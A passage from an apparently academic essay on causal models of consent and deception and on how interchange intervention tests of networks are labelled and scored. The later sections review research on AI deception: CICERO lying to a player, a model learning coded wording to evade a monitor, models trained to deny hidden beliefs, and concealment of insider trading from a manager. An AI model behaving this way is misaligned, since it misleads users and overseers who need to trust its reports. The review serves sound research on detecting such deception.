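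In three of the designs, parents could agree to the policy whatever their score. In these groups, 31 of the 32 parents who passed agreed (96.9%), as did 107 of the 110 who failed (97.3%). Clicking "agree" is therefore almost no evidence that a parent passed. Asking parents whether they understood the terms would not have helped much either. Across all six designs, about 85% said they did, but only about a third passed, even counting second attempts.

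Some of the 107 parents may have understood the terms by the time they agreed, because in the three designs that let everyone agree, the researchers showed parents the correct answers between the quiz and the decision. The decision was also hypothetical, and parents might read more carefully if a company were really going to collect their child's data.

An experimenter who builds test stories from consent records can use a click to set T but needs other evidence to set I. Legal requirements may not ensure that such evidence exists. Ma and colleagues read the GDPR as mainly requiring proof that a person agreed, rather than proof that they understood particular terms.

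### Deceived people who say yes

Sommers ran a series of online experiments with US adults on how ordinary people judge consent. In the first set of stories, one character makes her agreement depend on some fact, and another lies to her about it. Ellen, for example, refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank tells her that he is single. On the textbook model, I is 0 and her consent is invalid. Participants rated whether Ellen consented on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 77. Only 12% gave a rating below 50. They still thought Frank had behaved badly, rating the wrongness of his behaviour at 85 on average.

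Stories about other subjects mostly gave similar results. The table also includes stories from later experiments in the series:

| Story | What goes wrong | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| police search a flat | they lie about what they are looking for | 82 |
| Ellen sleeps with Frank | he lies about being married | 77 |
| a couple buys a house | the seller lies about termites | 73 |
| a volunteer joins a study | the researcher lies about its purpose | 73 |
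| a patient has ankle surgery | the doctor lies about insurance cover | 67 |
| a woman has sex with a man who has HIV | he lies about his status | 46 to 54 |
| a patient has bunion surgery | the doctor lies about insurance cover | 42 |
| Ann sleeps with Kevin | he threatens to reveal her secret | 31 |
| a woman has sex with her boyfriend's twin | he pretends to be her boyfriend | 26 |
| a patient has bunion surgery | she refused it | 8 |

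Participants seem to have considered more than whether the character said yes. Ann says yes in both versions of her story, but participants rated her consent at 31 on average when Kevin threatened her and 76 when he lied about being married. In a pilot study, people had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong. When Sommers added a story in which Kevin gets Ann drunk, participants rated her agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, at 5.5 after the lie, 3.9 after the drinks and 3.2 after the threat. So they cared about competence and coercion, and mostly disregarded deception.

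The bunion story is the weakest support for this conclusion. A patient about to have ankle surgery agrees to have her bunion removed under the same anaesthetic because the surgeon falsely tells her that her insurance will pay. Participants thought he deserved less punishment than if she had refused and he had operated anyway, so her agreement made some moral difference to them. But participants' average rating of her consent was below the midpoint, and when Sommers asked participants to vote as jurors, 60% said the surgeon had committed battery, compared with 69% when the patient had refused.

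The ratings for this story averaged 42, with a standard deviation of 43. That is not far below the largest possible for that average, about 49, so many participants must have chosen ratings near 0 or 100. The average therefore doesn't mean that people thought the patient had partly consented, and it doesn't give an experimenter a yes-or-no label for the story.

### Lies about the essence of an act

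People think some lies undermine consent. They gave the twin's deception a consent rating of only 26, and most called it rape. Sommers had considered whether people find consent whenever someone wholeheartedly wants what she agrees to at the time. That idea can't explain the rating, because the woman in this story does want to have sex with the man she takes for her boyfriend.

The remaining possible explanations are that the twin's lie defeats consent because it matters so much to the woman, or because it concerns what the act essentially is. Courts similarly distinguish fraud about the act itself from fraud about a reason for agreeing to it, but critics say there is no principled way to tell them apart.

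To separate the explanations, Sommers wrote stories in which a lie about the act matters less to the victim than a lie about something else. Brett volunteers to let a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to do something useful. In one version, the professor says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead. In the other, he says the students will learn something new, but they have already covered the material. Participants thought the lie about usefulness mattered more to Brett, yet they saw more consent in that version. The same pattern appeared in stories about a tattoo and a purchase, with 604 participants in all.

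If an experimenter decides that a lie concerns the "essence" of an act because it seems to defeat consent, her explanation is circular, and so is any variable she bases on it. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looks for an independent measure in the way people describe actions. She finds that a linguistic test based on the word "by" predicts people's judgements of consent, while one based on the phrase "basically doing" does not. Because she tried two tests and only one worked, the "by" test needs confirmation on new stories before anyone relies on it to set a variable.

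If the distinction holds up, the textbook variable I has two parts. Let E be 1 if the person knows the truth about the essence of the act, and D be 1 if she knows the truth about the other facts that matter to her. The textbook model and the ordinary one are then:

Textbook: V = C ∧ E ∧ D ∧ U
Ordinary: V = C ∧ E ∧ U

When no lie concerns the essence of the act, E is always 1 and the ordinary model reduces to V = C ∧ U. A network that follows this model will ignore whether the person was informed.

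### Being able to decide well

Competence raises a similar question, because a person can have the ability to think a decision through and not use it. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested whether people require the ability or its use. In one story, a doctor offers Marvin elective ankle surgery and he says yes. Some participants read that Marvin is able to weigh the pros and cons and does so. Others read that he is able to but doesn't give them a thought, and the rest that he is incapable of it. Participants rated the validity of his consent from 1 to 7:

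| Experiment | Able, and thinks it through | Able, but does not | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| surgery, sex or a police search (364 people) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| surgery, with four kinds of lapse (384 people) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| sale of a bracelet (153 people) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

The ability clearly affected the ratings in all three experiments. In the first two, failing to use it did not lower the ratings by a statistically reliable amount, even when Marvin gave in to an impulse, peer pressure or superstition and made the wrong choice for himself.

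The evidence that using the ability makes no difference is less secure. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers describe the statistical support for it in their second experiment as weak. When Marvin failed to seek out available information, one of the four lapses in that experiment, the rating for an able Marvin was closer to the rating for an unable one. In the third experiment, a hospital patient agrees to let someone sell her precious bracelet, and the ratings were lower when she failed to think about it. Participants also rated her abilities lower than those of the patient who thought it through, so they may have taken her carelessness as a sign that she was not really capable.

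On balance, C should record whether the person was able to make the decision, regardless of how well she made it. DeGrazia and Millum's definition of autonomous action agrees with ordinary judgement here. It requires that the person decided, or could have decided, in light of her own values. Other philosophers require the decision itself to be rational or to reflect the person's values, so a model of their view would need another variable.

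The ratings also suggest that people do not treat competence as strictly necessary. On average, participants rated Marvin's consent above the scale's midpoint of 4, leaning towards accepting it, even when he was unable to think the decision through. The average rating fell below the midpoint only for the bracelet's owner, whose heavy medication left her unable to think. The equation V = C ∧ U therefore idealizes ordinary judgement by making consent invalid whenever either condition is absent.

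### Scoring a network that ignores information

Suppose a network computes V = C ∧ U, and an experimenter tests it against the textbook model by swapping I. The three variables can take eight combinations of values, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of base and source. The counterfactual label is "valid" if C and U are 1 in the base and I is 1 in the source. The network doesn't use I, so the swap will not affect its answer as long as the copied activations contain neither C nor U.

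For comparison, take a second network that answers "invalid" to everything. The table sorts the 64 pairs by what happens to the textbook answer:

| Base | Value of I, base → source | Pairs | Textbook answer, before → after | C ∧ U network correct | Always "invalid" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or U is 0 | any | 48 | invalid → invalid | 48 | 48 |
| C and U are 1 | 1 → 1 | 4 | valid → valid | 4 | 0 |
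| C and U are 1 | 0 → 0 | 4 | invalid → invalid | 0 | 4 |
| C and U are 1 | 0 → 1 | 4 | invalid → valid | 4 | 0 |
| C and U are 1 | 1 → 0 | 4 | valid → invalid | 0 | 4 |
| **All** | | **64** | | **56** | **56** |

Both networks reach an IIA of 56/64, or 87.5%, although neither uses I. Most of the score comes from the 48 pairs in which the base already fails on competence or coercion, so the label is "invalid" whatever the source contains.

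Adding conditions makes this problem worse, because a network that always answers "invalid" scores 1 − 1/2ⁿ when n conditions must all hold and every combination is equally common. Splitting I into E and D gives four conditions, so that network would score 93.75%.

Swapping I should change the textbook answer in only eight of the 64 pairs, those in the last two rows above the total. Each network gets four of these right, a score of 50%. That is much more revealing than 87.5%, but it still doesn't distinguish the two networks. Reporting the two directions separately shows that the C ∧ U network is right whenever the label is "valid" and wrong whenever it is "invalid", while the other network does the opposite.

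The remaining 50% comes from pairs in which the network was already wrong before the swap. When the base describes a competent, uncoerced but uninformed person, the C ∧ U network answers "valid", which is wrong under the textbook model. Swapping in I = 1 changes the label to "valid", so the network's unchanged answer becomes correct. If a pair passes only when the network is right both before and after the swap, each network scores 0 out of 8, while a network that follows the textbook model and stores I where the experimenter is looking scores 8 out of 8.

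To learn what else the C ∧ U network does, the experimenter can swap U in the same way. The swap should change the textbook answer for eight pairs, all with a competent and informed person in the base. The C ∧ U network gets all eight right both before and after the swap, provided she has found where it stores U. The network that always answers "invalid" gets none of them right both times.

The experimenter should therefore choose mostly base stories in which every condition except the one she is swapping already holds, and use equal numbers of swaps in each direction. To test I, she would mostly use stories about competent people under no pressure, half of them informed and half deceived. Choosing pairs this way can rule out this reason for a misleading high score, though there are others.

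Choosing pairs this way also concentrates the test on stories whose labels people dispute. When a swap changes I from 1 to 0, the textbook label is "invalid", but most of Sommers's participants would probably say that Ellen consented to sleep with Frank. If the experimenter took her labels from the ordinary model, the same answers from the C ∧ U network would score 100% on all 64 pairs.

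## Writing a causal model of honesty and deception

Honesty depends on what a speaker believes and what she wants her listener to believe. When the speaker is a character in a story, the author can write both into the text, as with the facts about harm and consent. To test whether the network itself is honest, an experimenter needs the same facts about the network, but writing them into a prompt doesn't make them true.

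### Lying, deceiving and misleading

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a traditional definition of each term. To lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. By these definitions, a person can lie without being believed, but has deceived someone only if that person ends up with a false belief. Deception also doesn't require a statement, since someone who isn't a police officer can deceive others by wearing the uniform.

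To write these definitions as equations, take a proposition p and five variables, each of which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't:

- **S**: the speaker states p.
- **F**: p is false.
- **N**: the speaker believes that p is false.
- **I**: the speaker intends the hearer to believe p.
- **H**: the hearer comes to believe p as a result.

False statement = S ∧ F
Lie = S ∧ N ∧ I
Deception = F ∧ N ∧ I ∧ H

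Four of the encyclopedia's examples show how these can vary separately. The table assumes that Hillary and John both end up believing p. In Mary's example, p is that Mary hasn't seen Valentino this week.

| Story | S | F | N | I | H | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and is sincerely wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | false statement only |
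| A prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade, who happens to be there | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | lie only |
| Sophie tells Nicole that she has no homework, and Nicole doesn't believe her | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | false statement and lie |
| Mary saw her ex-boyfriend Valentino last night, but tells John only that Valentino has been ill for two weeks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | deception only |

Valentino really has been ill, so Mary misleads John with a true statement. Philosophers call this a palter.

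A swap can show which definition of lying a network follows when it judges such stories. The dictionary definition also requires the statement to be false, so it is S ∧ F ∧ N ∧ I. If the experimenter takes the prisoner's story as the base and copies F = 1 from Sophie's, the dictionary label changes from "no lie" to "lie", while the traditional label stays "lie".

Philosophers also disagree about the other variables. Suppose a student tells the dean she didn't cheat, though she knows he knows she did. She can't expect him to believe her, so on the traditional definition she isn't lying. Several philosophers think she is, and would drop I from the equation. Thomas Carson's definition of deception changes N instead, so that the speaker only has to lack the belief that p is true. On his definition, Michael deceives Gertrude if he convinces her that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether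 it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. An experimenter can write a separate equation for each view, as with harm and consent.

### Deception in a game

The equations above take N and I as given. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that works them out from behaviour. It applies to structural causal games, which are causal models where some variables are agents' decisions and others are their payoffs. A speaker deceives a hearer about p if:

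1. the speaker intentionally causes the hearer's decision;
2. the hearer believes p, and p is false;
3. the speaker does not believe p.

An agent believes p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that p is false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have been willing to choose a different policy had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

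Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending but only 1 by retreating, because the target would then attack.

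When a weak signaller defends, the target holds back, as it would if it had observed strength. It would have attacked if it had observed weakness. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller also intentionally caused the target's decision to hold back, because if the target were certain to hold back anyway, a weak signaller would retreat instead of defending and get 3 points.

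The signaller defends regardless of what it observes, so by this definition it has no belief about its own strength, even though it can observe that strength. This satisfies the third condition, and the definition correctly classifies the case as deception, because it only requires that the speaker not believe p. A version that required the speaker to believe p false, as N does, would not classify this as deception.

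Under this definition, a speaker can also deceive someone without having caused their mistaken belief. Suppose a customer has convinced himself that a ring is antique. The jeweller knows it isn't, but truthfully mentions that it is gold, and the customer buys it. All three conditions can hold, although on the traditional definition the jeweller hasn't deceived him.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks the conditions in every possible setting of a game. This is feasible because the war game has only two settings and their other game has six. They warn that checking every setting might become intractable in larger problems. A chat with a language model is a larger problem, and a single transcript doesn't record what the model would have said if it had observed something else.

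In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as regularly giving others false beliefs as a way of achieving something other than telling the truth. The definition requires the people who hear an AI system to have beliefs, but it doesn't require the system to have beliefs or any other mental state. One of their examples is CICERO, Meta's program for the strategy game *Diplomacy*, which told another player after a ten-minute outage that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They also include language models that imitate human text and so repeat common misconceptions, for instance that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. In a structural causal game, repeating a misconception would count as deception only if the model chose its words for their effect on someone's decision.

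Park and colleagues' definition is useful for assessing risk, since a reader who picks up a false belief about arthritis is misinformed whatever the cause. They reply similarly to the objection that language models only play roles and believe nothing they say, arguing that a model can still do harm in a deceptive role. But the definition is hard to use in an interchange intervention test. It describes a pattern across many outputs, so it doesn't give a label for an individual pair of inputs, and it contains no internal variable to swap.

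### A character's honesty and the network's own

When a network judges whether Mary was honest with John, the values of the variables come from the text. The experimenter can set N to 1 by writing that Mary remembers last night perfectly well. The source input can be a story about someone who has forgotten.

If the network is the speaker, N has to record what the network believes. The experimenter could compute the adder's S in the first section from the inputs x and y, but nobody has an equation that computes a network's belief from its prompt. Writing "You believe that the vault is empty" in the prompt might change what the network believes, start a role-play or do neither. Without a value for N, the experimenter can't work out the counterfactual label. She also can't read N off the activations, because the purpose of the test is to find N there. Researchers also need these labels when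 they patch attention heads (the components that move information between words) between honest and deceptive continuations.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind consider detectors that could warn us when a model is deceiving its users or developers. To evaluate such a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have these examples, and they call this the primary bottleneck for research on AI deception.

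They take a practical view of belief, in which a system believes something to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. This works fairly well for animals because we have a good idea of what they want, so we can infer their beliefs from their actions. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and a model that only chats takes no actions that could contradict its words.

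### Strategy, reflex and role-play

Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, while an opossum that plays dead is following an instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play, may or may not be deceiving its owner strategically. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

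The same ambiguity arises in trained models. In one case that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarizes loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewards the model for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalizes it for mentioning nationality. The model learns to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might be planning to fool the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect it is a habit but say this needs investigation.

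A causal model shows how strategic deception differs from a reflex. In strategic deception, what the hearer believes or would come to believe affects the answer, so the causal model needs a variable for those beliefs. In a reflex, the trigger directly causes the answer. Both can produce the same transcript, and only changing what the hearer knows would distinguish them.

Role-play is another source of doubtful labels. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty in language models, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK would label this reply dishonest, even though it reads like fiction.

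To test whether models take such prompts seriously, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see them in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked what job the author of a MASK prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed AI researcher or AI safety researcher. These answers suggest that the models may not take the prompts seriously, but the question itself encourages a model to consider whether a prompt is artificial, which it might not have done while answering the President.

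A second case study uses an early version of a dataset that has since been revised. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter but often then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. Telling him this would defeat any attempt to deceive him. Gemma may have been looking for a way to refuse while still giving a letter, or it may have tried to deceive him and failed to hide the attempt.

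Labels can also be wrong because they cover only one proposition. In another MASK prompt, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know. The model admits that they do, but invents a professional pest-control service and claims that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK counts this answer as honest because it checks only whether the model denied that the staff knew.

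### When a prompt changes the belief

Many researchers find out what a model believes by asking it under a neutral prompt, then assume it still believes this under a prompt that encourages lying. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, that it was Alibaba's model Qwen. If Gemini then says it is Qwen, the usual method labels the answer a lie.

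Smith and colleagues then told the model it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. After the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. After the Qwen prompt, it usually kept its new identity unless they gave it strong evidence or used prompts resembling jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's training. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had changed the model's belief. If so, N is 0 and the answer is a sincere mistake.

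Gemini might instead just be following its system prompt closely. Smith and colleagues doubt this because Gemini dropped the identity easily when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" or assigned it an implausible character. But the evidence doesn't rule this explanation out. Companies often sell a model under their own product name, and a model that had learned to keep such a name would behave in the same way without changing any belief. The value of I is also uncertain under this explanation, since a model can obey an instruction without any wish to mislead.

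### Five ways round the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds and think that all of them help but none is enough.

Researchers could try to detect whenever a model says something it believes to be false, whatever the purpose. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception. But the label still depends on N, and it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood. This method would also miss palters like Mary's, since she says nothing false. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions, which would help with palters. If John asks Mary directly whether she saw Valentino, she has to lie, admit it or dodge the question.

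A researcher can label answers as honest or deceptive by reading the chain of thought, the text that many models write while reasoning towards an answer. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. If it doesn't, she will label the answer honest, so she can't tell whether her detector would catch deception that the model never writes down. More capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out, or write it in a form that people can't read.

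One approach is to train a known belief into the model, but someone still has to check that the training worked, which means establishing what the model believes. Training a model to lie may only give it a habit of making false statements, and training it to hide its lies makes its beliefs harder to check. Smith and colleagues see more promise in instilling beliefs that affect more than the model's assertions.

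Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) take up this suggestion in *Did you lie?*. At the UK AI Security Institute, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to act on a belief or pursue a hidden behaviour, and to deny it when asked. One version assumes that the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it notes the user's gender in its chain of thought and writes the feminine "allée". When asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender. The translation is evidence for N that doesn't depend on the denial, and the researchers checked that the assumption carried over to tasks outside the training.

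Cooney and colleagues point out that this method is circular, because showing that a model holds the belief it denies already detects the lie. The test can therefore only include lies that are detectable in some setting. Detector accuracy also depended heavily on the examples. For detectors that read activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.5 is chance. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had chosen beliefs that were visible in it. They found limited evidence that most of seven earlier families of trained models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so when a detector fails on those models, either the detector may be poor or the answers may have been wrongly labelled as lies.

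Researchers can study deception in real tasks, where a model that uses tools can do one thing and report another. That mismatch is better evidence of what the model believes than two conflicting statements are. But each action in a real task has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such tasks at all.

A detector trained on simple lies might also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but nobody can check it without labelled examples of strategic deception.

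One of their proposals for future work doesn't need labelled statements. Two equally skilled players compete at a game that rewards lying, and one gets a lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. This could validate a detector, but an interchange intervention test would still need a label for every swap.

Even with correct labels, distributed alignment search might find no variable for deception. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves away to open a line for another, without any component that represents them. It finds each one through its search for good moves. Smith and colleagues don't think that language models work in quite this way, but deceptive answers might similarly lack a common internal cause. If so, a low score from distributed alignment search would not mean that the model was honest.

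### From a deceptive answer to its cause

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, starts with a program that flips two coins. One decides whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it will admit this. In a quarter of runs it trades and conceals the trade, though nothing in the program chose concealment in order to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov describes four ways in which researchers could make a similar mistake about a language model:

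| Name | The mistake |
|---|---|
| deferred commitment | taking a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it |
| selection misattribution | taking the answer that came out as the one the model preferred |
| utility misattribution | taking a preference for a false answer as a preference for misleading someone |
| emergence misattribution | taking deceptive behaviour in a new setting as a strategy that the model developed by itself |

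Shkolnikov tested each on two open models, Gemma 4 26B from Google and Qwen 3.6 27B from Alibaba. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, with public code and data, and some of its comparisons failed the study's own checks. Its logical points are more reliable than its effect sizes.

In the experiment on deferred commitment, the prompt lists ten numbered options and tells the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to this point, every run has the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run can contain its own secret choice. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. In a separate version that asked for the number itself, both models recovered it in all 160 cases.

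The models can evidently keep a secret when there is one. Luo and colleagues had run a similar game and interpreted the changing answers as drift in the model's belief, but in Shkolnikov's version the drift all but disappeared once there was a choice to report. An experimenter who used the "DONE" runs as sources would be trying to copy a secret number that doesn't exist.

To study selection, Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log and asked whether it contained more than a given number of entries of a certain kind. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a sampling rule then picks one, so the output can be false even if the true answer had a higher probability. Under the sampling settings used, a false answer was possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false. A test of the network's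 own honesty should therefore compare the probabilities of the two answers rather than rely on one sample.

The remaining experiments adapt a stock-trading scenario that other researchers had used to study deception. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. A manager called Amy then asks whether Alpha received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured the probability of the concealing answer as a share of the total probability of both answers.

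If concealment is a means to an end, it should depend on what Alpha gains by it. Telling the model that its objective was to maximize returns raised concealment by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment protected the gains. It also raised concealment by 3 and 4 points when concealing would lose the gains, where a model that was only pursuing the stated objective should have concealed less. But answers to the check questions suggested that the models hadn't reliably understood the payoff rules, so these results don't settle whether concealment depends on the gain.

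Shkolnikov also tried to separate the character's aims from the model's. The prompt said that Alpha was fictional and that the model would receive its own score for the experiment. The model's own score shifted the answer by about 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 for Alpha's gains. Shkolnikov treats the result as exploratory, partly because the two stakes weren't comparable.

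To test where the strategy comes from, Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave Alpha a motive to conceal the tip with one that also told it how to do so. Adding the instruction raised concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models could reason first, and Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before it revealed the answer, the increases were about 36 and 29 points, respectively. A motive alone therefore had much less effect than a motive and a strategy together. Shkolnikov had not preregistered this experiment. It also can't show that any concealment without the instruction originated with the model, because the training data could have supplied the strategy.

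### What Amy knows

The most useful result for a causal model of deception comes from varying what Amy knows. In one version of the prompt, she knows only what Alpha reports about the origin of any trade, and in the other she has already seen the message with the tip. With the payoff held neutral, concealment was 33 points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when Amy didn't know. A reflex to deny everything would not produce this difference, because it would not depend on whether Amy could be misled, and she can be misled only when she hasn't seen the tip.

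The effect varied greatly with the wording of the question, which the averages don't show. The differences were 59 and 25 points for positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively framed ones. The effect may also have a simpler explanation. The sentence that makes Amy aware states that someone told Alpha about the merger before it was public, which is almost the answer to her question. Repeating that fact may make a truthful answer more likely whatever Amy knows. A better control would mention the fact in both versions and change only who knows it. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up with different wording, but it did not establish that Amy's beliefs explain the effect.

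Even so, Amy's knowledge is a variable that an author can set in the text, which makes this part of a causal model testable. Let U be 1 if Amy is unaware of the tip and 0 if she already knows. In stories where Alpha has traded on the tip, one high-level model is

Conceal = U

and a rival model conceals whatever Amy knows. Shkolnikov changed only the prompts. An interchange intervention would take a base in which Amy knows and copy the stored value of U from a source in which she doesn't. The first model predicts a move towards concealment and the rival predicts no change. Because the measured effects are shifts in probability, and a shift of a few points may leave the same answer on top, the experimenter should record the size of the shift as well as the IIA.

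If the network passed, she would know that it uses Amy's knowledge to work out what Alpha says. She still wouldn't have a value for N or I, because the network may be writing Alpha's lines as fiction, without intending to mislead anyone.

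## Testing without one agreed model

Harm, consent and deception each have several causal models, and none gives verdicts that everyone accepts. An experimenter still needs labels, and how she should get them depends on why people disagree with the models. There are at least three possible reasons.

### Vague, contested and tacit concepts

A concept is vague if it has borderline cases. Some people are clearly bald and others clearly are not, but as Varzi (2003) points out in *Vagueness*, nothing in our concept of baldness or our use of the word fixes an exact number of hairs. Being informed is similar. Suppose a leaflet lists ten facts about an operation, and we know how many of them the patient in a test story understood. A patient who understood all ten is informed and one who understood none is not, but no particular number in between seems to mark the boundary.

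A contested concept has rival conceptions, each of which may be precise. In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) contrast "triangle", which people routinely understand in one way, with contested concepts such as democracy. They take the term from the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956). In the tumour case, the family and the hospital have this kind of disagreement about the default utility. Each can state an exact value, so more precision would not settle the dispute.

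People can also apply a concept without being able to state the rule they follow. Most English speakers can hear that "a red big ball" is wrong, but few can say why. Sommers's participants treated a lie about who someone is differently from a lie about whether he is married, and she needed further experiments to look for the rule behind this. An experimenter studying such a concept may have many labels that people agree on but no equation for the rule.

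People's answers give a rough way to tell these apart. If individuals hesitate over a story or change their minds when they read it again, the concept is probably vague. If different people give firm but opposite answers, it is probably contested. If they agree on the answer but explain it poorly or in conflicting ways, their competence is probably tacit. Many concepts will show all three patterns across different stories.

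### The value of a borderline variable

In the causal models of consent, the variable I is 1 if the patient is informed and 0 if she isn't. Theories of vagueness differ on what value I has when she understood five facts out of ten. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory among the most popular of these theories.

On the epistemic theory, the boundary is sharp and we don't know where it is. The variable I is therefore 0 or 1 in every story, and the causal model needs no change. But the experimenter doesn't know the labels for some borderline stories. If she guesses, she may mark a network wrong for putting the boundary in the right place, so she should leave those stories out or report how much a wrong guess could change the score.

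Supervaluationism considers a vague word's precisifications, which are the ways of making it exact that fit how competent people use it. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. The variable I has no definite value for the patient who understood five facts, but the label for a swap is still definite if it doesn't depend on that value. Suppose the base story is about this patient and the experimenter copies U = 0, meaning coercion, from another story. On the textbook model V = C ∧ I ∧ U, her consent is now invalid wherever we draw the line for being informed.

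The degree theory allows values between 0 and 1, so I might be 0.6. The equation then needs rewriting, because ∧ was defined only for 0 and 1. Two common choices are to take the minimum of the values or to multiply them. If C is 1, I is 0.6 and U is 0.5, V is 0.5 by the first rule and 0.3 by the second. Both rules agree with the original equation when every value is 0 or 1, so the experimenter cannot use clear cases to choose between them.

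Collins argues in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* that the epistemic theory and supervaluationism both fail to account for vagueness, and that fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, may do better. An experimenter doesn't have to decide which theory is right before running a test. She can derive test procedures from the theories and compare the results.

### Fixing one definition

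The most direct procedure is to choose one definition and state it. Adcock and Collier describe this practice in social science with four levels. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings people associate with a word. The *systematized concept* is the version a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. *Indicators* are the procedures for scoring cases, and *scores* are the results. A measurement is valid if its scores capture the systematized concept. Adcock and Collier treat disputes about the background concept as important but separate.

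Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm could serve as the systematized concept, with a default utility written down for every story. The indicator would be the instructions for working out the values from a story, and the scores would be the labels.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend a version of these steps for evaluating generative AI. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A researcher chooses the groups, defines demeaning text by a set of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and adds up how often each pattern occurs. People who know nothing about machine learning can then criticize the definition. They might point out that the patterns leave out common slurs, or that they miss a more polite way of demeaning disabled people, which is to call them "inspirational".

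A researcher who skips this step still ends up with one or more definitions. Wallach and colleagues criticize StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, for going straight from a broad description to crowdworkers' judgements. The workers had to rely on their own understanding and could disagree about whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype. In an interchange intervention test, labels from such workers could mix several definitions, so a network that consistently followed one of them would lose points.

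Adcock and Collier note that the background concept limits which definitions are plausible, and that a researcher who goes outside those limits risks being dismissed or misunderstood. They also advise researchers to explain why a definition suits their purpose rather than claim that the background concept rules out every rival. For example, an experimenter who wants to know whether a network could assess negligence claims has a reason to take the default from clinical guidelines.

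Adcock and Collier allow researchers to revise a definition in light of the scores. The experimenter can revise hers when people's judgements show that it misses something, but, as with the default utility, she has to stop revising it before she runs the swaps.

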